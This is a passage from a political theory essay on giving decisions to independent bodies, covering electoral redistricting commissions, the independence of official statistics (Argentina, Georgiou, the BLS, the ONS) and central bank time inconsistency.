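Richard Bellamy, a British political theorist, reaches a similar conclusion from within the republican tradition. A passage quoted in *Democracy and Judicial Review* sets out the view that one person, one vote gives citizens roughly equal political resources, and that majority rule treats their views impartially. Competition between parties also creates a balance of power in which each side has reason to listen to the others and compromise. On this account "the democratic process *is* the constitution", so a republican can have checks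 on power without handing decisions to unelected people.

The legal scholar Richard Fallon replied to Waldron in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008), arguing that legislatures and courts should each be able to veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. He does not claim that judges understand rights better than legislators do. Suppose that a legislature fails to stop one in ten such laws, and that a court would miss one in ten of those that reach it. Only one in a hundred would get past both. The court improves protection here even though it is no more reliable than the legislature.

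A second veto will also stop some good laws, which may be acceptable if violating a right is worse than losing a useful policy. Fallon's argument gives little support to a body that decides alone, such as a central bank, because that body makes the decision in parliament's place, whereas a court adds a second check to a law that parliament has passed.

Pettit allows that shared reasons may support settling a dispute by majority vote. He can therefore accept Waldron's argument from equal respect as one such reason, and then ask whether other reasons outweigh it in a particular case. On electoral boundaries, equal respect supports Pettit's position, because a party that draws the map can win most of the seats with a minority of the votes. Legislators then do not represent citizens equally, even though each has an equal vote in parliament.

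Waldron would have less reason to object to taking redistricting away from legislators. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) relies on assumptions about a society's democratic institutions, its courts, its commitment to rights and its disagreements about them. One is that those institutions are in reasonably good working order, which is doubtful where incumbents choose their own voters.

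In other cases, representatives can vote on a contested goal and write it into a mandate, leaving an arm's-length body to pursue it. Equal votes then settle the part people disagree about most. But if the mandate is so vague that the body has to choose the goal itself, Waldron and Bellamy have the better argument, because the body's members would be settling a political disagreement by voting among themselves.

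### Ingham's theorem

Pettit's reply to Waldron works only if shared reasons can control government. In *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, the political scientist Sean Ingham (2015) doubts that they give people as much control as Pettit promises. He examines the fuller theory in Pettit's book *On the People's Terms*, where Pettit says that the people should give government a direction that everyone willing to live on equal terms with others is actually disposed to accept. But the institutions Pettit describes guarantee only that policies will not break any norm that everyone accepts.

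A policy can pass that test and still be unacceptable to many people. Someone may agree with the philosopher John Rawls that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. She will reject a policy that makes the poor poorer, but if others do not share her principle, the policy may break no shared norm. Everybody might reject a policy, each for a different reason, even if it breaks no norm that they all accept. Ingham compares this to a student who accepts the university's rules on grading but not the grade his professor gave him.

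Ingham then shows that shared norms can make a government respond perversely when people change their minds. Suppose it must choose plan A, B or C. It likes C best, then A, then B. Joan and Tom both accept a norm of efficiency, which permits all three plans, and a norm of fair opportunity, which permits only A and B. Tom also accepts a norm of merit, which permits only B. The norms they share rule out C, so the government chooses A, which Tom finds unacceptable.

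Tom then gives up merit and fair opportunity and adopts Rawls's principle, which in this example permits only A, so he now agrees with the government's choice. But his change also means that he and Joan no longer share the norm of fair opportunity. The government is therefore free to choose C instead of A, and it does.

Ingham tries to exclude such cases with a condition he calls positive responsiveness. A citizen has a reason to favour A over C if she accepts a norm that permits A and forbids C. The government may switch from A to C only if somebody has gained a reason to favour C over A, or no longer has any reason to favour A over C. Tom had a reason to favour A over C before he changed his mind, and he has one afterwards, so the switch breaks the condition.

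The theorem concerns any rule that selects a policy from three or more options based on the norms citizens accept. If the chosen policy always satisfies the norms that every citizen accepts, and the rule is positively responsive, then the rule must have a dictator, meaning one citizen whose norms the policy always satisfies, whatever anyone else believes.

Ingham derives this from a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. They showed that if at least three options can win, a voting rule either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Ingham turns a voter's ranking into a set of norms. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C accepts one norm that permits only A, another that permits A or B, and a third that permits all three. If everyone ranks A first, everyone accepts the norm that permits only A, so A must win, and the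 same goes for B and C. Positive responsiveness prevents anyone from gaining by a false report. A rule that met both of Ingham's conditions without a dictator would therefore produce a voting rule that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved impossible.

Ingham does not conclude that Pettit's account of popular control is wrong. He thinks that if one requirement has to be dropped, it should be positive responsiveness, which he finds less compelling than equality or obedience to shared norms. He also suggests that popular control might depend on more than which norms people accept, for example on how strongly they prefer one policy to another.

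Pettit could accept that suggestion, because his shared reasons only narrow the choice and he wants an acceptable procedure to settle what is left. If Joan and Tom could vote on the remaining plans, the government would not be free to pick C merely because it liked C. Voting has paradoxes too, but they are a problem for every theory of democracy.

People may accept how a policy is made without accepting the policy itself, and this problem is harder to solve. By 2019 Pettit had adopted a less demanding standard, that people can regard an unwelcome decision as tough luck because they share equally in controlling how government decides. This standard fits his institutions better, but it gives citizens less than a direction for government that they all accept. Shared norms also restrain government less as people come to have fewer of them in common. A divided legislature would then find it harder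 to agree on a mandate precise enough to constrain an arm's-length body.

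## Electoral boundaries and legislators' stake in their own seats

Electoral boundaries should be the easiest case for Pettit. A legislator who helps draw her own district faces an obvious temptation to favor herself, and enough places have given the job to someone else that researchers can compare the results.

### Three seats for ten voters

Suppose 25 voters are divided equally among five districts. Ten support the Orange party and fifteen the Purple party. If the districts contain 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 Orange supporters, Orange wins three districts by three votes to two and loses the other two heavily. It takes 60% of the seats with 40% of the votes. If legislators draw the districts, Orange can use its majority to keep the map.

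Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee proposed a measure of this advantage, the efficiency gap, which compares how many votes each party wastes. A party wastes every vote for a losing candidate and every vote that a winning candidate did not need. Here a candidate needs three votes to win. Orange wastes one vote, in the fourth district. Purple wastes nine: two in each of the three districts it loses, one spare vote in the fourth district and two in the fifth. The efficiency gap is the difference between the two totals divided by all the votes cast, so it is 8/25, or 32%, in Orange's favour.

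The same 25 people could produce very different results.

| Orange supporters in each district | Seats Orange wins | Votes Orange wastes | Votes Purple wastes | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 32% for Orange |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40% for Purple |
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8% for Orange |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8% for Orange |

Orange gets its proportional share of two seats under both of the last two maps, and the efficiency gap is equally small. But when the districts contain 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0 Orange supporters, every seat is safe, so sitting members of both parties might well agree on that map. Their deal would not show up in the efficiency gap, which measures only one party's advantage over the other.

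A lopsided map can also arise without cheating. Suppose ten of the fifteen Purple supporters live in the city centre, and the other five live among Orange supporters in the suburbs. A mapmaker who wants compact districts divides the centre into two, both entirely Purple, and the suburbs into three. If the suburban districts contain 3, 3 and 4 Orange supporters, Orange wins all three and the gap is 32% again.

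Democrats in the United States similarly cluster in cities. In *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025) call the result "unintentional gerrymandering". They estimate that in a tied national election under 2020 conditions, geography alone would have given the Republican Party an advantage of about ten seats in the House of Representatives. That is more than the party gained from deliberate gerrymandering, in which politicians draw districts to favour their own side.

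### Commissions and their instructions

Australia's Commonwealth Electoral Act assigns the redrawing of a state's federal districts to a committee of four officials: the national electoral commissioner, the electoral commission's senior officer in the state, and the state's surveyor-general and auditor-general. They must keep the number of voters in each district nearly equal, both when they draw the map and on a projected date a few years later. Within those limits, they consider communities of interest, transport links and physical features. Anyone can object to the draft, and a larger panel that includes a judge hears the objections and makes the final decision. Parliament cannot veto a map, but it can amend the Act.

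Michigan has ordinary citizens draw its electoral districts. Its voters amended the state constitution in 2018 to take this power away from the legislature. The secretary of state now picks thirteen commissioners at random from a pool of applicants: four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who belong to neither party. Recent candidates, officeholders and lobbyists cannot serve. Legislative leaders may strike a limited number of names from the pool, but neither they nor the governor can veto the map. A final map needs votes from all three groups of commissioners, and the state's courts can review it.

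Other American reforms left politicians with more control. New York's bipartisan commission could not agree on a map after the 2020 census, so the job passed to the legislature, according to the working-paper version of *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues, 2024). Critics called the legislature's map a Democratic gerrymander. The state's highest court struck it down, and a court-appointed expert drew another. Ohio's commission consisted of legislators and statewide officials, and the state supreme court repeatedly rejected its maps, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

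Whoever draws the map needs instructions, and reasonable instructions conflict. In the example of the city and its suburbs, compact districts give Purple two of the five seats for 60% of the votes. To give Purple its proportional share of three, a commission would have to draw long districts from the centre into the suburbs, which might split neighbourhoods that want to stay together. A commission that wanted close contests would draw a third map. American states give their mapmakers different instructions. Colorado requires them to maximise competitive districts, Iowa specifies how to measure compactness, and Michigan ranks fairness between parties above compactness.

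"Fairness between parties" also has several meanings. *Partisan Gerrymandering and Disaggregated Redistricting* (Cox, 2005) explains one of them, which is that a map should treat the parties symmetrically. If the Democrats would win 60% of the seats with 53% of the votes, the map is symmetric if the Republicans would win the same share of seats with the same share of votes. Someone who wants seats to be proportional to votes would still call that map unfair.

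There is no agreed standard for the best map, but people do agree that a line should not be moved merely to save a particular member's seat, because no shared reason supports doing so. Ranking the other criteria is a political choice, but voters or legislators can make it in the commission's mandate, years before anyone knows which seats it will affect. If the mandate is vague, the commissioners have to rank the criteria themselves, when they can already see from the map who would gain.

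### How the maps compare

Warshaw, McGhee and Migurski (2022), in *Districts for a New Decade*, compared the American maps of 2021–22 according to who drew them. Their main figures, given in Good Authority's *redistricting commissions draw fairer districts than politicians do*, cover only states with at least three congressional districts. When either Democrats or Republicans drew the map, the efficiency gap averaged about 10% in their own party's favour. When commissions, courts or divided governments drew it, the average was indistinguishable from zero. Commissions also drew competitive congressional districts about ten percentage points more often than partisan legislatures did, but the difference was only about 2.5 points for state legislative districts.

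Divided governments did as well as commissions on bias, even though politicians still drew the lines. Much of the benefit may therefore come from denying one party sole control. But a divided government can still make a deal that keeps every incumbent safe, so a gap near zero does not prove that its members ignored their own seats.

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, separated the effects of gerrymandering from those of geography. For each state, they compared the real map with thousands of computer-drawn maps that obeyed the state's rules and ignored party. The real map gave Republicans about two extra seats in Texas and Democrats slightly less than two in Illinois. Across the country, these differences gave Republicans 8.6 extra seats and Democrats 6.2, so most of the bias cancelled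 out.

Voters had fewer competitive races and less influence over how many seats each party won, and these losses did not cancel out. Only 34 of the 435 House districts were highly competitive, whereas the simulated maps had about 50. An extra percentage point of the national vote gained a party 7.8 seats, compared with 9.2 under neutral maps.

Commissions could not have restored all the lost competition. Jasny and colleagues found that the number of highly competitive districts fell from 47 in the 2010 maps to 34 in the 2020 maps. But the number in the simulated maps also fell, from 67 to 50, because cities had become more Democratic and the countryside more Republican.

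Kenny and colleagues also found that Michigan's map leaned towards the Democrats and Iowa's towards the Republicans, though nonpartisan bodies drew both. The researchers did not try to establish anyone's motives. Their method would miss any bias in a state's own rules, because the simulated maps follow those rules.

States that set up commissions may differ from other states in ways that also affect their maps. To address this, McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2026), in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, studied changes over time. They modeled each state's procedure as a game in which somebody draws a map, others may veto it, and a court or backup body settles any deadlock. They used this model to score how far a party could tilt the final map. They then tested whether maps changed more between 2010 and 2020 in states where the score had changed,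 using simulated maps to account for geography.

Moving redistricting from a legislature controlled by one party to an independent commission reduced a party's excess seats by about half a seat per state. That is substantial, since gerrymandering usually gains a party less than one or two seats in a state. The share of competitive seats rose from 25% to 38% on average. Commissions in which parties have no veto, such as Michigan's, had larger effects than those in which parties keep some control, such as Ohio's.

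These estimates are imprecise. In the working paper, the 95% interval for the half-seat effect ran from almost zero to just over one seat. The working paper also projected that Michigan's system would give Democrats 22 more seats if every state adopted it, while the published article projects 7.8 and warns that such figures involve extrapolation. Earlier researchers disagreed about commissions, and several found little or no effect. Still, the simple comparison of maps and the comparison over time both favour commissions, so the evidence for Pettit's position here is stronger than what he offered.

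### Vermeule's objection

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, thinks it is too easy to condemn legislators for judging their own cause. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), he calls the maxim that no one should do so an "exaggerated and misleading half-truth" and makes two arguments against it that apply to electoral districts.

Taking redistricting away from legislators may not put it in impartial hands. Somebody has to create a commission and appoint its members, and politicians will try to choose people who suit them. If the commission then disappoints them, they can attack it. In Arizona, legislative leaders choose four of the five commissioners from a list that a nominating panel prepares, and those four choose the chair. In 2011 the state's Republican governor and senate removed the chair, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Arizona's supreme court reinstated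 her the same month. Vermeule points out that such open fights are rare, but that commissioners may draw their maps to avoid one.

Giving judges the final say may only shift the problem to them, since politicians appoint some judges and other judges run for election. Kenny and colleagues leave open whether North Carolina's courts, where judges run in partisan elections, should count as partisan mapmakers.

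Vermeule also argues that impartiality has drawbacks. Players at a local tennis tournament call their own lines in the early rounds because the organisers cannot afford a referee for every match. Legislators often know their districts better than any outsider could, including things that are hard to write down, such as which suburbs residents regard as one place. Taking a decision away from an interested party can also make that party dependent on whoever decides instead. At the convention of 1787, Madison thought it "indecent" for members of Congress to set their own pay, but he also warned that they would depend on the states if the states paid them. The convention let Congress set its own pay by law. Several delegates thought the risk of abuse was low, perhaps because voters would notice a large rise.

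A defender of commissions can accept that everybody has some stake in electoral boundaries and still deny that all stakes are equal. A legislator whose district loses a suburb that supports her may lose her job. A commissioner from the same party may be sorry to see her go, but he shares that interest with millions of other people and keeps his own job. Vermeule himself lists conflicts of interest in roughly this order, from a judge who is a party to the case, to one with money at stake, to one whose friends or relatives have money at stake, to one whose branch of government might gain some power. He also remarks that Madison stretched the maxim that no one should judge his own case when he applied it to laws that favour a whole faction. The maxim applies much more directly to a legislator who draws the boundary of her own seat.

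Vermeule can accept most of this, because he wants designers to compare the biases of all the available bodies, and commissions did better in such a comparison for American districts. But his suspicion of politicians also fits the evidence, since reforms did less where parties kept some control. Michigan avoided part of the problem because voters created its commission and the members were chosen by random draw.

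The argument from expertise is weaker. A legislator doesn't need a vote on the map to share what she knows about which suburbs belong together. She can tell a commission at a public hearing, where people who live there can contradict her. She also knows which streets vote for her, and the public would rather she didn't use that knowledge.

### When only one side has a commission

American states normally redraw congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Republican-controlled states to redraw theirs early to help the party keep the House in the 2026 elections. Texas responded with a map meant to gain Republicans up to five seats.

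Democrats wanted to respond to Republican redistricting in Texas by redrawing California's map, which an independent citizens commission had drawn. The legislature's Democratic leaders drew a replacement that aimed to gain their party five seats, and asked voters to approve it as Proposition 50. The ballot text referred to Texas, according to KIOS's *After California's vote to counter Trump, here's where redistricting stands* (2025), and the measure passed overwhelmingly in November 2025. WTOP News' *What's next in the national redistricting fight* (2025) pointed out that Republican gains in Texas and Democratic gains in California might cancel out.

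WTOP News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026) reported in June that Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, while Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in California and Utah. A judge had imposed Utah's map. A commission of politicians, most of them Republicans, drew Ohio's. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

Republicans redrew House districts but still lost their majority to Democrats in November 2026. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* estimated that Democrats would hold between 251 and 268 seats. The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* published an ABC Audio list of fifteen districts that Republicans had redrawn. A day after the election, twelve had results, and Democrats had won ten of those. Democrats had also won all six seats they were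 targeting in California and Utah. ABC Color's *¿Qué pasó con el plan de Trump para retener el Congreso* (2026) reported that Republicans took only one of their five targets in Texas, and that in Florida they had lost three of four and were narrowly behind in the other.

A "dummymander" is a gerrymander that ends up helping the other side. A party that spreads its voters thinly to win more seats has less protection when opinion turns against it. The Orange party, for example, wins three seats with ten supporters by winning each by a single vote, so it loses all three if one supporter in each of those districts changes sides. A republican would still object to a gerrymander that backfired, because politicians would still have chosen their voters.

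Proposition 50 only suspended California's commission, which is due to draw congressional districts again after the 2030 census. The override was also open, since voters approved it after a public campaign. But this procedure did not keep out the partisan motive that the commission was meant to guard against. Legislators drew a map to help their own party, and many of the voters who approved it wanted that party to win.

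Cox had described the problem twenty years earlier. Each state draws only its own share of the House, so nobody can tell from one state's map whether the whole House is biased. A fair map in California could make the House less fair if Texas kept a biased one. By Kenny and colleagues' figures, removing all 6.2 seats of Democratic advantage while leaving the Republican 8.6 would have increased the net Republican bias from a little over two seats to 8.6.

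The Week's *There's only 1 real solution to partisan gerrymandering* argued after the 2020 census that mainly liberal states were adopting reform, and that some of them already wanted to fight back. A voter in such a state could support commissions everywhere but oppose one in their own state if other states did not adopt them too.

Cancelling one gerrymander with another may make the balance in the House fairer, but it does not help the voters whom each one disadvantages. A Republican in rural northern California whose district now contains more Democrats is not better represented just because a Democrat in Houston has the opposite complaint. Both vote in districts that somebody drew to defeat them, so by Pettit's tough-luck test neither can put the result down to bad luck.

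Some restraints held even during the contest. Michigan and Arizona kept their existing maps. Virginia's voters, who had earlier approved a commission, also approved new districts that might have gained Democrats up to four seats, but the state's supreme court threw them out. Republican senators in Indiana and South Carolina and Democratic senators in Maryland did not pass maps that would have helped their own parties. A commission can therefore survive for a while even when other states reject the idea. But its survival depends on courts, on rules that make it hard to remove, and on politicians who turn down an advantage. California shows that a large state can quickly change its policy.

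In Australia, one national law governs federal districts in every state, so no state has to reform before the others. The US Constitution would allow something similar, because it lets Congress override state rules for congressional elections. Congress has already used this power to require single-member districts. Members voting on a national system of commissions would again be judges in their own cause, but their stake would be less direct if the law took effect only after the next census, because fewer of them could predict how the commissions would affect their seats.

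## Official statistics and governments' stake in their own record

Voters in a fairly drawn district still need to know how well the government has done. They can see shops closing in their own street but not the national unemployment rate, so they rely on official statistics. Ministers want good figures for much the same reason that legislators want safe seats. If ministers also control the figures, they are judging their own record.

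The risk of falsified statistics is a separate reason to make statistics offices independent, because the harm spreads well beyond one decision. People use the inflation rate to decide how to vote, what pay rise to ask for and whether to believe the finance minister. A government that falsifies it weakens their control over everything else it does, since they can't contest a problem they don't know about. People have the same reason to doubt a company's tests of its own AI models, because the company has a stake in the results.

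Independence also restricts democracy less in official statistics than it would in sentencing. A chief statistician who reports that unemployment has risen does not decide what to do about it. The parties can still argue about whether to cut taxes or build roads, and a majority can still decide, as Urbinati and Waldron would want.

### Where politicians can interfere

A minister who wants next month's unemployment figure to look better has less noticeable options than ordering her officials to publish a lower number. Too many people would know about such an order.

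She could change the definition, for instance by no longer counting people on training schemes as unemployed. Or she could change the method, for instance by altering how statisticians adjust for people who don't answer the survey. Few outsiders can follow an argument about these adjustments, so a biased change may pass for an improvement. If the statisticians object, she could replace them, or let them know she might.

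A minister could also control when a figure comes out without changing it. She might delay a bad figure from a week before an election to a week after it. Many statistical offices publish their release dates months ahead, which makes a delay obvious. A minister who sees the figure a day early can prepare an excuse or schedule a bigger announcement for the same morning. Early access can also move markets. In June 2018 President Trump, who already knew the monthly jobs figures, tweeted about an hour before their release that he was looking forward to seeing them. Traders reasonably guessed that the news was good.

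### Argentina's price index

Argentina's government began interfering with its consumer price index in 2007. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), it intervened in the national statistics office and tried to identify the retailers whose prices the office sampled. Statistical offices have good reason to keep these names secret, because an official who knew them could press only those shops to hold down their prices.

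The economist Alberto Cavallo checked Argentina's official price index without the government's help. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used prices from the website of the country's largest supermarket, gathered between October 2007 and March 2011. Inflation averaged 20.1% a year online and 8.5% in the official index. At those rates, shopping that cost 100 pesos at the start would cost about 190 pesos three and a half years later by the online index, and about 133 by the official one.

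Prices from one supermarket leave out rent and bus fares, and groceries might have risen faster than other prices. But when Cavallo applied the same method to the largest supermarkets in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation in online prices stayed close to the official figures. Anyone defending the Argentine index would have to explain why supermarket prices were misleading in Argentina but not in the other four countries.

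A low official inflation rate made the government look better and also saved it money, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the price index. The error could also affect other statistics. If the official price of a basic basket of food rises too slowly, so does the poverty line based on it, and fewer families are counted as poor.

Shoppers can at least notice when food prices double. They have no such way to check a budget deficit.

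### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Xafa (2025) writes in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that before Greece's debt crisis, "Greek statistics" had become another term for fraud. When the crisis broke in late 2009, Greece's European creditors demanded accurate figures. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist at the International Monetary Fund, became president of a newly independent statistics agency, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he sent Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, revised figures for 2006 to 2009. He put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, according to Bankingnews' *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026).

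Politicians on both right and left accused ELSTAT of inflating the deficit and so pushing Greece deeper into austerity. In December 2014 Alexis Tsipras, who became prime minister a month later, asked in a speech why the agency had done it. The accusation let both of the main parties of those years blame Georgiou and foreign lenders for the cuts. But the timing counts against the accusation, because Greece agreed its first rescue loan in May 2010, three months before Georgiou started. European institutions accepted his figures.

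Georgiou then spent well over a decade in the Greek courts.

| Accusation | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| Inflating the 2009 deficit | Cleared him for the third time in 2019 |
| Breach of duty | Acquitted him in 2016, convicted him on appeal in 2017, upheld the conviction in 2018 and annulled it in 2026 |
| "Simple slander", criminal case | Convicted him in 2016; the Supreme Court later annulled the ruling |
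| "Simple slander", civil case | Ordered damages in 2017 and upheld the order in 2021; the Supreme Court annulled the 2021 ruling in 2023 |

Georgiou was convicted of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's board to approve them, and he received a suspended two-year sentence. His lawyer, in an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News, compared this to being charged over a fatal crash and convicted of not renewing a driving licence. Yet the European code of practice for statistics gives the head of the statistics office sole responsibility for such decisions. A board vote on the size of a deficit cannot make the figure more accurate and may make it less so.

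*Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (American Statistical Association, 2021) explains that simple slander covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. A statistician can hardly correct a false figure without damaging the reputation of whoever produced it.

In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial on the breach of duty charge. Amstat News (2023) reported that the Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July. Greece's Supreme Court then reopened the case. According to *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη*, a column in the newspaper Ta Nea, the Supreme Court annulled the conviction in the summer of 2026, relying on the European code to find that the 2017 court had misinterpreted the law. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto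 dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) also reported the annulment.

Xafa calls the prosecutions politically motivated, but she supports Georgiou, and the prosecutors' motives are hard to prove, especially as several Greek courts ruled in his favour. The law still protected his figures much better than it protected him, and his successors can fear prosecution without knowing who was behind his.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

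On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000. The BLS revises its figures routinely because some employers reply late, but these revisions were unusually large. President Trump accused the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the report and dismissed her the same day. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that he had no evidence. McEntarfer's four-year term did not protect her, and courts have since been deciding how far Congress may protect other officials from dismissal.

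Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the BLS, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. A longtime deputy ran the agency for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the BLS as an economist in 2015. That morning the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

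Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data. The BLS continued to publish unwelcome figures after the dismissal, including job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. Its staff deserve credit for this, but accurate figures now depend partly on the president's restraint. The dismissal may also hurt the president, because if the BLS reports a jobs boom just before an election, his opponents will have a reason to doubt it even if it is true.

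The BLS has also lost some of its capacity to measure the economy. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations across the federal government. It has cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 prevented it from collecting the household data for October, so for the first time a month has no unemployment rate. A legislature can weaken a statistical office by underfunding it, without changing any figures, and both parties had underfunded the BLS for years.

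The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, mostly people who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that the change will cover statisticians, who have no say in policy but whose figures affect it.

### Legal protections

The UK's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 is meant to protect statistics and the people who produce them. It set up a board, the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. The board must promote and safeguard statistics that "serve the public good". It oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), writes a code of practice and checks whether statistics follow it. A National Statistician is in charge of producing statistics, and a separate official heads the regulator.

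The Authority can also correct politicians in public. In 2017 its chair accused Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, of a "clear misuse of official statistics" for repeating the claim that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week by leaving the European Union.

The Act left ministers some room to interfere. They set the rules on early access to statistics, although in 2017 the ONS stopped showing ministers its own figures early. Many official statistics come from outside the ONS. *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority by Professor Denise Lievesley CBE* (2024) describes a system that includes units of only a handful of statisticians inside government departments. The code applies to these statisticians too, but they work for the departments whose performance they may be measuring.

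The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under these ten principles, statistical agencies should make useful statistics available impartially, because citizens are entitled to public information. Agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and explain them, and they may comment when somebody misuses their figures. They must keep data about individuals confidential.

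Nobody can enforce these principles in court. Argentina's government began interfering with its price index thirteen years after the UN commission adopted them. Written standards can still help, as the European code helped Georgiou, but Greece's courts took nine years to correct his conviction.

### When an independent office gets it wrong

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates Britain's unemployment rate from the Labour Force Survey, which asks a sample of households about their work. By 2023 fewer than one household in five was answering. A smaller sample makes the figures vary more from month to month. They may also be biased if, for example, people with long working hours are the hardest to reach. The ONS withdrew the survey's figures in October 2023.

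The ONS had plenty of warning. Beyond the Vote's summary of evidence to a parliamentary committee says that the statistics regulator published concerns about response rates in March 2020 and in 2021 wrote to the ONS's leaders about underinvestment. City AM's *Probe launched into ONS governance and data quality* reports that in 2025 David Miles of the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, told MPs that people should have "much less confidence in the employment statistics than they used to". The ONS also had problems with its trade figures and its producer price index.

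The Cabinet Office and the UK Statistics Authority asked Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, to investigate. Devereux (2025), in *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, attributed most of the problems to "ONS's own performance". He found senior staff reluctant "to hear and act on difficult news", a phrase that Prospect (2025), a union with members at the ONS, quoted with approval. He also thought earlier repairs had been too piecemeal.

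The National Statistician had traditionally also been the ONS's administrative head. After the Devereux review, the Cabinet Office and the Authority agreed to recruit a separate administrative head with experience of running a complex organisation, according to Civil Service World's *Devereux review highlights ‘deep seated issues’ at ONS*. In November the Office for Statistics Regulation was still asking for a prioritised programme of quality reviews in its *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS* (2025).

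Devereux blamed management rather than ministers. Independence can remove a minister's motive to slant the figures, but it can't make households answer a survey or make managers listen. It might even make poor work easier to ignore, because a minister who must keep out of statistical decisions has less reason to ask awkward questions. A statistical office therefore needs critics who can see its methods and response rates. In Britain the regulator noticed the problems early but could not make the ONS fix them in time.

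### Who counts as unemployed or poor

However accurate their survey is, statisticians still have to decide whom to count as unemployed. Under the usual international definition, people are unemployed if they have no job, have recently looked for one and could start soon. Suppose a town has 540 people in work and 60 looking for work, so its unemployment rate is 10%. If 30 of the 60 give up looking but still want a job, they no longer count, and the rate falls to about 5% although nobody has found work. If the definition included everyone who wanted a job, the rate would still be 10%.

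Both figures can be correct. The narrower definition is useful for measuring how many people are competing for jobs, and the broader one for measuring how many lack the work they want. In this town, a government proud of its record will prefer the narrower definition.

Definitions of poverty raise the same difficulty. One common measure counts households as poor if they have less than 60% of the median income, the income of the household in the middle. Take five households with incomes of £10,000, £17,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £60,000. The poverty line is £18,000, so two of them are poor. If a recession cuts the middle income to £25,000, the line falls to £15,000 and the household on £17,000 no longer counts as poor, though its income hasn't changed. A fixed line would avoid this, but after decades of growth it might miss people who can't afford what everyone around them takes for granted.

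Statisticians can measure income, but they have no technical way to decide whether poverty means having too little to live on or falling too far behind other people. Legislators can reasonably choose a definition for a purpose such as deciding who receives a benefit or setting a target for reducing child poverty, but they should not be able to stop statisticians from publishing the other measures. If a definition changes, statisticians can recalculate the figures for earlier years using the new one, so that the government gets no credit for a fall in poverty that comes only from the change.

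Pettit's override needs a similar limit. A legislature may openly tell a statistical office to measure something new or drop an old survey. If it could also change the reported inflation rate from 8% to 5%, citizens could not rely on the office's figures to check on the government.

Some decisions mix technical and political questions. The UK Statistics Authority thinks the retail prices index, an old measure of inflation, often overstates how fast prices rise, and wants to correct the method. Many rail fares and student loans have followed this index, so a lower figure would help passengers and borrowers, but owners of government bonds linked to the index would lose money. The 2007 Act gave the chancellor a veto over changes that would seriously harm some of these bondholders, and the government used it to delay the correction until 2030. Statisticians can judge whether the index overstates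 inflation, but who should bear the cost of correcting it is a political question, especially as the Treasury pays the bondholders and would save money by changing an index they relied on when they bought.

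## Interest rates and the temptation to break a promise

A government can also short-change its bondholders without tampering with the price index. Most government bonds pay fixed sums of money, so if prices rise faster than the buyers expected, the government repays them in money that buys less. It therefore has good reason to promise low inflation before it sells the bonds, and a reason to break that promise afterwards. This problem, called time inconsistency, is the usual reason given for letting an independent central bank set interest rates.

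A central bank affects inflation mainly through interest rates. When it cuts them, people borrow and spend more. Firms hire more workers for a while, and prices rise faster.

### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, because protecting them would cost too much. The government announces that it will build no dams. People build houses anyway, because they know the government will change its mind once the town floods. It does, and the country ends up with houses on the flood plain and an expensive dam to pay for.

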